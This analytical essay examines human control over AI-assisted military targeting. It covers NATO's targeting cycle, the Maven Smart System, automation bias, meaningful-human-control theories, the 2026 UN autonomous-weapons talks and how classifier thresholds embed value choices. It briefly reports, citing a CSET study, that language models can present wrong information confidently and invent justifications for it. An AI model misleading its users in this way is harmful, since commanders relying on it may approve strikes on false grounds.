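# Human agency and command decision-making in digitised military operations

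## How commanders decide and what digital systems change

Military command is the authority to direct armed forces and the responsibility for what they do. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition of command and control, which covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and putting orders into effect. The commander of a large operation works through a headquarters, where staff officers collect information, work out options and turn decisions into orders. Computer programs have helped with parts of this work for half a century. They now combine reports from satellites, drones and intercepted communications, mark possible targets, rank possible responses and draft summaries. A person still makes the formal decision, but relies on information that other people and programs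 have already processed extensively.

### Who does what in a headquarters

The commander sets the aim and the limits, chooses among the options and answers for the result. Under mission command, which many Western armies practise, subordinates choose how to achieve the aim within those limits. In a paper on planning joint fires (the combined use of artillery, missiles and air-delivered weapons), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff apply this idea to targeting. The commander gives guidance on the desired effects, and subordinates develop the targets.

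The operations staff turn the aim into tasks for particular units and stop those units from interfering with each other. Intelligence analysts work out where the enemy is, what a given building is for and how reliable the reports about it are. A legal adviser tells the commander whether the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use weapons) permit an attack, but does not make the decision. The United States notes, in a reservation attached to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), that its own doctrine requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets.

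Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, estimated that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, although armies usually class their work as support. Her study drew on targeting courses, wargames and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The percentage is rough, but if it is nearly right, a headquarters that introduces software through its intelligence branch is putting it where most of the targeting is done.

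### One planned strike

Suppose NATO is at war and wants to cut an enemy army's fuel supply, and an oil refinery is one possible target. The targeting cycle starts with setting objectives, continues with finding, checking and approving targets, and ends with attacking them and assessing the results. NATO divides the cycle into six phases, which overlap in practice and which staffs often repeat.

The North Atlantic Council, on which all member states sit, first sets the objectives and approves broad classes of target. If it has not approved fuel infrastructure, the staff cannot propose the refinery as a target. In phase 1, the joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces, translates the political aims into military tasks, such as reducing the fuel that reaches the front within stated limits on civilian damage.

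Phase 2 is target development, which can take months. Analysts study the whole fuel system: storage, pumps, pipelines, power supply and the links between them. Ekelhof gives the example of a refinery, where a strike on the wrong point might start a large fire, endanger people nearby and wreck a plant that someone will later have to pay to rebuild. The analysts may therefore recommend a different point in the system, or non-lethal means. Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking that the information is correct and that the plant still has the function recorded in its file. The next step, validation, is to ask whether the attack serves the commander's objectives, whether the law permits it, and what would happen if nobody attacked.

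One of the force's components, such as the air component, nominates a target, meaning it proposes an attack. A working group reviews the nomination and passes it to a board, where the chief targeting officer, the legal adviser and the director of operations may brief the commander. The commander approves, rejects or suspends the target. Approved targets join the prioritised list.

In phase 3 specialists match the target with a type and quantity of weapon and estimate the collateral damage. The commander needs that estimate to judge proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. In phase 4 the commander gives final approval and the target is assigned to a component. In phase 5 that component's planners go through the same steps in finer detail, take the legally required precautions, locate the target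 again and attack it. Phase 6 is assessment, and the findings go back to phase 1. Imagery may show a burnt-out tank within hours, but the effect on the enemy army's fuel may stay unclear for weeks.

NATO warns in its 2021 doctrine that the word "target" does not make a thing lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. NATO also removed vetting, the check on whether the intelligence is right, from its common procedure and left it to national practice.

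### A decision as the output of a process

At the board, the commander may say only "approved". An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, not the moment of approval, and that changing the process changes the decision. In the refinery case, somebody chose which part of the fuel system to study, dropped several candidates, ranked the rest and reduced months of analysis to a short briefing. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the commander can reject any option on the list but can hardly ask for one that an analyst discarded in the second week.

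The same article describes a more formal version, in which US Army planners mark "decision points", the places and times at which they expect the commander to face a key choice. They enter these in a decision support matrix, in effect a spreadsheet that pairs events with responses. One entry might be that the reserve moves if enemy armour crosses the river. Much of the decision is therefore made during planning, and during the operation intelligence staff determine whether the event has happened. Once a program is used to detect the event, the thresholds its designers chose become part of the command decision.

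Human staffs have always filtered what commanders see. A program applies the same filter to thousands of items at once, so a single flaw repeats across all of them, and commanders cannot always question it the way they would question a staff officer. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that tools not used for targeting, such as those for logistics or personnel, can also affect later decisions to use force, because they help determine which units and weapons are available.

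### From decision aids to data platforms

The US military was interested in automating command by the 1960s. Decision support systems came into use in the 1970s. These are programs that gather information, analyse it or recommend actions, but leave the formal decision to a person. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which are branching sets of questions that experts wrote by hand. Such a program always returns the same answer for the same input, and a simple example is calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched Strategic Computing, a decade-long programme whose aims included battle management systems to help commanders make sense of combat data.

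Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued what it now calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service and of close allies. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the seamless connection of any sensor to any decider and any weapon as still more a vision than a reality, even after the advances in Ukraine and the Iran war.

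Engineers once wrote rules for these tools, but with machine learning they train a program on many examples instead. The program can then pick out tanks in a video or patterns in radio traffic, though often no one can trace how it reached a given result. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text themselves, came last. Their makers advertise them for briefings, reports and explanations. Wood and colleagues object to discussing all of these tools as "AI", because a criticism that applies to an image recogniser may not apply to a text generator.

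It is more helpful here to divide digital tools by use, as Nadibaidze and colleagues do, into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. For a convoy of fuel trucks, a descriptive tool shows where the trucks are, a predictive one estimates where they will be tomorrow, and a prescriptive one proposes which to strike and with what. One platform may do all three, and a staff officer who moves from the first to the last leaves more of the judgement to the software at each step.

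### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented platform is the American Maven Smart System, which the US Joint Staff, the regional combatant commands and NATO allies now use. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software search drone video. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had collected more than four million hours of footage. Google took part in the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main industrial partner since.

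*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a platform that can take in drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents and show the results on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and Nadibaidze and colleagues report that blue boxes mark zones that forces must not strike. A user can select a detected object and see a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons within reach, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

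Language models also let analysts use ordinary English to query documents they have uploaded, look for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. CSIS's account of these tools relies largely on Palantir's documentation and demonstrations and on interviews with former and anonymous officials. These sources are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how staffs use them in combat. The underlying model has so far been Anthropic's Claude. After a contract dispute in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it, an order Anthropic is contesting in court. Staff used to Claude may have to learn how another model behaves.

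Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that US forces relied on the system for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She said it found possible targets, while people checked its output and made the decisions. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It calls this a tenfold increase on earlier capacity but does not explain the calculation. The total does not show how many targets were correct, and one strike in that war hit a school in Minab. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make the system a formal, budgeted acquisition programme.

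In an often-repeated comparison, Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000.

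This claim dates from before 2025 and concerns an earlier version of the software. Probasco's team gathered its material between June 2023 and February 2024 from unattributed interviews and one exercise it attended. The corps achieved the result in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy trying to deceive anyone. Probasco deliberately withheld the system's details and did not state how the army measured performance or how many errors either group made. The two headcounts may not be comparable, since one covers the people in a cell and the other covers the staff who supported one. The figure is decent evidence that software can take over much of the work of collecting and passing on information, but it provides no evidence about accuracy in war. CSIS repeats the figure and adds that the system has improved dramatically since,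 but gives no newer measurement.

Probasco also reported that army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Where the person stands

Maven is a decision support system, so a person is supposed to judge each proposed attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The human judgement comes earlier, when someone decides to activate the weapon in a certain place, for a certain time and against a certain kind of target. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people kept the critical decisions about when and how to employ them.

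The two kinds of system can be used together. A staff might use a decision support system to choose where to send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight.

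Officials and scholars commonly describe the human role by its place in a loop. A person "in the loop" must authorise each attack. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have only limited time to veto an attack. When people are "out of the loop" (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks without human involvement or oversight.

Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in the decision process and little else. Two officers can both be in the loop but work under very different conditions. One may have twenty minutes, the original images, a colleague who knows the district and a commander who accepts refusals. The other may have a queue of nominations, a confidence score beside each and a superior who asks why the queue is long. Bode warns that the second kind of involvement can be nominal, since a rule that only requires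 a human does not account for that person's needs, skills and weaknesses, or for how the machine influences their behaviour. One well-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, and Bode notes that stress and pressure make it worse.

The label also draws attention to the last few seconds before a weapon fires. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, examined recent battlefield experience for lessons about autonomous weapons. It concluded that focusing on the final trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians and recommended safeguards in targeting practice, policy and testing as well. Governments have meanwhile argued over standards of control that would require more than a human presence.

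Bode prefers to start from human agency, a person's capacity to form a judgement, choose between real alternatives and act on the choice. She argues that when an officer works with software, the resulting choice cannot be divided neatly into a human part and a machine part, and she calls this distributed agency. In the yellow-box example, the program influences where the analyst looks, the analyst decides which boxes to confirm, and programmers and data labellers decided long before what would count as a vehicle. Bode places such practices on a spectrum by how much room they leave for the person.

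She criticises the practice of giving people the tasks that people do well and machines the rest, a principle that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted in a 2018 concept note. Critics have long argued that a new division of work creates new weaknesses. For example, people are poor at staying alert while they watch a machine that is nearly always right. The idea of distributed agency describes this better than the loop does, but it is less useful for deciding whom to blame when something goes wrong, because a program cannot stand trial and the people who built, bought and used it took part in very different ways.

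### What commanders gain and what worries the critics

The case for digitisation starts with the amount of data, which is more than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Without software to sort this material, an army will leave most of it unseen, including images that would have shown civilians at a target.

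Another argument for digital systems is that they reduce workload. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor has a clear interest in the project's success, but Probasco also found many inefficiencies and opportunities for error in the manual process. Bode adds that some armed forces, including those of Britain and Japan, struggle to recruit and keep enough people to do the work by hand.

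Speed is also useful in defence. According to Ekelhof, NATO would face difficulty in a surprise invasion because target analysis takes months and governments hesitate to conduct it on countries with which they are at peace. A force that runs out of prepared targets in the first days or weeks must react to events, and checks suffer most when targeting is hurried and improvised. Faster preparation would leave more room for deliberate choices. Ekelhof also thinks that technology could increase human control by helping commanders understand their surroundings better. A single map showing friendly units, civilian populations and no-strike zones is an improvement on printouts from separate terminals.

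Critics accept much of this but worry about the risks. CSET's report on decision support for commanders warns that systems fail when conditions differ from their training data, and that no amount of computing can remove uncertainty about what an enemy will do. Combat data are scarce, and enemies plant false data. Language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. CSET also expects organisations to rush or understaff decisions because they overrate the software. Trabucco and Larsen add that commercial models are often opaque to the armed forces that buy them, and that the volume of data can overwhelm the people meant to oversee the system.

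Much of the disagreement is about how a headquarters uses the time it saves. Suppose software halves the time a team needs to prepare a target. The commander can keep the number of targets steady and give the team the saved hours for checking, or double the number and leave no extra time for checking. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but the measurements it reports are of speed and staffing. Whether rigour suffers will depend largely on the tempo the commander chooses, the size of the team and the checks the headquarters requires. RUSI finds that these organisational, procedural and human elements of targeting have received far less attention than the technology.

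## What counts as human control

Most governments agree that people must keep control over the use of force. They disagree about how much a person has to know and be able to do for that control to be real, and about whether a new treaty should require it. Officials and diplomats wrote most of the competing formulas with autonomous weapons in mind. An officer who approves targets proposed by a decision support system works under different conditions, and some of the formulas do not apply to that officer.

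### The competing formulas

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini write in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that the group wanted to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control. By this standard, a signature on a target list is weak evidence of control, and an inspector would have to find out what the signatory knew and could have done. Supporters have never agreed on how much control is enough. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and on those that target people, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

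US policy uses the term "judgement" instead of "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks, explains that this wording was deliberately chosen to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions", and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. It also describes a safety system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot loses manual control for a few seconds, but the machine does what the pilot would want. A commander could similarly satisfy the directive by judging beforehand that a weapon will attack the right targets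 in a given place and then activating it.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Sari (2026), a legal scholar who studies target selection by autonomous weapons, still cites the 2023 version, which suggests it was current when he wrote, though it may have been amended since. Even if the directive is unchanged, the priorities around it have shifted. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, as head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that pressed the department to adopt AI faster. He ordered it to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add limits of their own, and to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy does not amend the directive, but pressure for speed may leave officers less time for the judgement the directive requires.

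In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence settled on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits, so the British formula permits much of what the American one does. The ministry's wider principles cover all its military AI and call for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 principles are equally broad and require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both sets of principles therefore apply to a platform such as Maven, whereas Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons. The principles are also the least specific, and do not specify how long a staff officer should spend on a target nomination.

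The most detailed wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to ensure it. A human in a responsible chain of command would assess the legal obligations. States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. They would also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and people could deactivate it in time or it would disable itself.

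Suppose a commander wants to release a loitering munition over ten kilometres of road for one hour, to destroy any fuel truck it recognises. Under American policy, a careful decision at the moment of release might be enough. British policy could permit the same mission, since it limits where and how long the weapon operates. The December draft would also require a limit on the number of attacks and a means of stopping the weapon. An advocate of meaningful human control would ask whether the commander could foresee what else might be on that road.

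The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would probably forbid the mission. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. A tanker truck that the army hired for the morning poses the same problem.

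### Tracking and tracing

These formulas list what people should do but do not explain what it means to control a process that other people and machines carry out. The Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

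Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. "System" here can include people and procedures as well as the device. A system that attacked meets the condition only if it would have held back had there been a good reason to. A weapon can meet the condition without anyone steering it in real time. It can also fail with an operator at the joystick, if the operator cannot see what matters.

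Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

In the refinery strike described earlier, the commander has approved a night attack on a pumping station because nobody works there after dark. That afternoon the plant's managers move a repair crew to the night shift, and new images show a row of parked cars. If the software flags the cars, or a planner looks again and stops the attack, the process has tracked the commander's reason. If the software discards the cars as clutter and nobody opens the image, the attack goes ahead on a reason that no longer holds. The commander was in the loop and acted in good faith, but on this account did not control the strike.

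Tracing can fail in the same strike for other reasons. Suppose the commander thinks the confidence score is the chance that the building still pumps fuel for the army, when it measures how closely the roof resembles roofs in the training images. An analyst knows what the score measures but not that the board treats it as decisive, and the engineer who set the threshold has never heard of the refinery. None of them understands enough to answer for the whole strike. Even if the headquarters had a perfect record of who did what, it would have only traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct events afterwards, and would not meet the tracing condition.

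The account is better at locating a failure than at measuring control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how many changed circumstances a process must respond to, and people can disagree about whose reasons count. A process that carried out a commander's wish to harm civilians would respond to somebody's reasons. Requiring the reasons to be moral excludes that case, but people then have to argue about which reasons are moral, and in war the law settles only part of that argument. The tracing requirement is also hard to meet when even engineers cannot explain how a model reached a result. A workable reading would require someone to know how often and under what conditions the model fails, even if nobody can follow its inner workings.

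### Extending the standard to decision support

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a decision support system can fall short of human control even though a person always takes the final decision. They hold that people have three functions in the use of weapons: to catch the machine's failures, to bear responsibility, and to act as moral agents when lives are at stake. A reviewer who is short of time, overloaded with information and under pressure from superiors cannot perform the first function, which leaves what they call "a procedural façade of control".

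Amoroso and colleagues develop the argument through two cases, which differ in why time is short. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more of those minutes to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that a system with high average accuracy can still raise a false alarm in a given case. They add that machine-learning systems make mistakes no human observer would make and often give no intelligible reasons. Officers would therefore have to verify the warning, which could use up the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long verification would take, so they give a reason to doubt the gain in time but do not rule it out. The doubt is still serious, because a single false alarm could start a nuclear war.

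Their other case is Gaza, where they argue that commanders created the shortage. Citing unnamed Israeli sources, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that automation had raised the number of potential targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. Reviewers felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described its systems as tools for analysts, who it says examine targets independently.

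Amoroso and colleagues call the use of these systems "alleged" but conclude that the practice breached the duty to take precautions. That conclusion holds only if the unnamed sources described normal practice accurately. The case for a wider standard requires only that a headquarters could work in the way the sources describe and still say truthfully that a human approved every target. If that is possible, a rule requiring human approval is too weak.

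The paper bases its requirement on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. As the paper restates it, people must be able to assess whether a weapon's design or use confines it to legitimate targets, and to intervene. With decision support, the main risk is that software distorts what the commander believes. Decision-makers should therefore be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are true, form considered judgements about its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice.

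To make this practical, they propose that designers take account of human limits. An interface might deliberately slow down a high-stakes decision or warn that the user is probably relying on it too much. Armed forces should state who is responsible for what during design, deployment and operation. Training should teach informed scepticism about the system as well as how to run it. They would like states to write these measures into a treaty, but they doubt that governments will agree to one soon. They suggest national doctrine and military manuals as the next best place, from which customary law might eventually develop.

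The requirement needs a limit, because a staff that had to verify every fuel forecast this way would gain little from its software. It makes most sense for outputs on which an attack depends, including ones that look like background, such as a map layer that marks a building as empty.

### Objections to a new standard

American diplomats have objected that the terms are unclear. In 2025 they argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and that the law of armed conflict did not require it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. They added that states interpret such terms differently and that combining judgement and control would leave more room for interpretation. They said the experts should instead spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help to carry them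 out.

This is a fair criticism of the phrase alone, though it applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment". It has less force against the December draft, which listed specific measures. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also records that the US delegation was asking for flexibility on the exercise of human judgement when the experts came to finish their text in September 2026. It is reasonable for a government to ask for either precision or flexibility, but hard to get both in the same paragraph.

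Others hold that existing law is enough. Russia took this view at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript titled the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own methods and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey took a similar position shortly before the experts adopted their report, according to another United Nations transcript. It understood the references to control and human judgement to set no standard beyond existing law and not to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

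Part of this objection is correct. The law of armed conflict already obliges people to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm and take precautions. An officer who cannot assess a recommendation cannot do these things properly, and Amoroso and colleagues themselves think that existing rules already support a demand for meaningful control over decision support. On this point, a new text would only make explicit what the law implies. Austria saw value in that because it feared that many separate national interpretations would undermine the law. Some proposals go further. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and says its prohibitions would add to existing law. Existing law does not settle whether to adopt such prohibitions, so governments have to decide that as a matter of policy.

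The case for flexibility is strongest in missile defence. A ship's crew may have seconds to decide, while the staff planning the refinery strike have months, so no sensible rule would require both to spend the same number of minutes on each target. But the attacker imposes the crew's time limit, whereas a headquarters that sets a daily quota of targets creates its own shortage of time and can end it by lowering the quota.

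### The UN talks and their outcome in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus at a session that began on 4 September. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting what they had agreed. The non-binding text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, states that humanitarian law applies to them, and sets out related prohibitions. It also requires control and human judgement, and includes measures to reduce risk and ensure that people answer for the use of these weapons.

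Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was deleted from the text in the last hours of the talks. The final version omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had covered international law more widely. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on such changes. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

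The loss of predictability and traceability matters most to a commander. The ICRC called predictable and reliable functions essential to meaningful human control, because an officer cannot otherwise anticipate what a weapon will do.

The wording on control may also have changed. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the experts to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The Turkish delegate afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", and the chair seems to have used the same words. If the adopted text has that order, it expressly describes only the judgment as human. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the report as affirming that both must be human.

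The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to make the next decision. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In September, Britain and China had asked for a new mandate that could win general agreement, without calling for a treaty.

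LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the proceedings. It places Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine's position is notable given the Ukrainian loitering munitions that Bode mentions.

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different commitments. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal that all the others support.

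Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the parties chose the word "develop" after some delegations refused "negotiate". A News reports that the group of experts will develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until the experts finish, existing law applies and no treaty defines human control.

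Decision support systems appear to fall outside these talks. The December draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The version that states agreed in September has a similar sequence, ending in the use of force, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). A program such as Maven does not carry out the last step, because an officer orders the strike. The draft's instruction to reduce automation bias would therefore not apply to it, although its users face that risk every day.

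Hours before the adoption, however, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the experts had considered wording based on its purpose or main function but had not adopted it. On that reading, a platform that is connected to weapons and could complete an attack without approval would count as an autonomous weapon, even if its maker sold it as decision support and its users normally approved each strike.

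The chair also distinguished a class of targets, within which the weapon selects targets itself, from a specific group that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks only such a group seems to fall outside the characterisation. But if software proposed the formation and an officer accepted it after a few seconds, it is doubtful that the personnel determined it themselves. The chair's explanation does not settle such cases, and the requirement of Amoroso and colleagues would matter most in them.

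### A test for a single decision

A headquarters needs to know before 2028 whether its officers control their decisions. The requirement for decision support, the tracing condition and the accounts of pressure on reviewers suggest five questions its staff can ask about anyone whose approval they rely on.

| Does the person have | Evidence for a yes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information? | The original images or reports, their dates, and what the staff know about civilians nearby | Only a score and a box on a map |
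| Time? | Enough minutes to examine that evidence, given the number of nominations waiting | A quota, or a queue that leaves seconds for each target |
| Understanding? | Knowledge of what the score measures and when the system tends to fail | A belief that a high score makes a target lawful |
| Authority? | Orders that allow the person to reject, delay or return a nomination | A role limited to adding comments |
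| Practical freedom to refuse? | Earlier refusals that superiors accepted without penalty | Praise for approvals, and demands for justification only after refusals |

If any one condition is clearly not met, the person is not in control, because the other conditions cannot make up for it. Twenty minutes are of little use to an officer who cannot open the image. In the refinery case, the commander had authority and time but misunderstood the score. The reviewer in the Lavender account had formal authority but, if the account is accurate, almost no time and little practical freedom.

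Two people can meet the conditions together if the headquarters connects them properly. The analyst at the refinery understood the score, and the commander could stop the attack. A rule requiring the analyst to brief the board on what the score means, and allowing the analyst to ask the board to suspend the target, would have connected the analyst's knowledge with the commander's authority.

When a machine has to fire within seconds, the questions about human control apply to the earlier decision to let it fire automatically. Before switching a ship's defences to automatic, the captain should know what else is flying nearby, what the system may mistake for a missile and how to turn the system off. The captain should also be free to leave it off.

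Officers may answer yes to all five questions out of pride or caution, so a staff should compare the answers with its own records. The system's logs may record how long each reviewer kept a nomination open, whether anyone looked at the source image and how often people refused. A refusal rate near zero may mean that the nominations are excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading them. During an exercise, the staff could test this by inserting a few nominations it knows to be wrong.

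## Choosing which decisions to delegate

Someone has to settle who makes a decision before a staff can ask whether that officer controls it. Commanders routinely assign decisions in this way. For example, they may let a captain choose her own route and a program calculate the fuel, but allow nobody below the general to order a strike across the border. Digital systems increase the number of decisions the general can delegate, and also make it easier to take decisions back from the captain.

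### Inferences and value choices

A common rule of thumb is that machines may draw inferences, but people should make value choices. An inference is a conclusion about the world, such as that the vehicle under the trees is a fuel truck. A value choice is a decision about what to do and what harm to accept, such as whether to destroy the truck when a farmhouse stands forty metres away.

The rule has some merit, because people can often check later whether an inference was right, which lets engineers count a program's errors. No such check exists for a value choice, such as how many farmhouses a fuel truck is worth. Software can still help with a value choice once a person has supplied the values. For example, if the commander says how much delay is acceptable to keep a convoy out of a village, a program can compare fifty routes.

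A classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a truck counts as military. Suppose the program gives each truck a probability *p* of belonging to the enemy army. Let *M* be the harm of leaving a military truck unmarked and *C* the harm of marking a civilian one. Marking a truck does less expected harm than leaving it unmarked when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *M*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If wrongly marking a civilian truck is 99 times as bad as missing a military one, it should be 0.99. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 has treated the first error as nine times as bad as the second, perhaps without noticing.

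A program might search images of 1,000 trucks for the 100 that belong to the army. With a low threshold, it finds 95 of them and wrongly marks 45 civilian trucks. With a high threshold, it finds 70 and wrongly marks five. Raising the threshold therefore means that the program wrongly marks 40 fewer civilian trucks but misses 25 more army trucks. A better program might reduce both errors, but with this one, nobody can choose between the two thresholds by examining the images more closely.

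The right threshold also depends on how the marks are used. If an analyst examines every marked truck, 45 false marks add an hour or two of work, and the low threshold makes sense. If a drone attacks every marked truck, the same errors may kill 45 drivers. A headquarters therefore makes a serious mistake if it attacks using a threshold that engineers chose for review. The commander does not have to do the algebra, but should see both kinds of error side by side and approve the threshold separately for each use.

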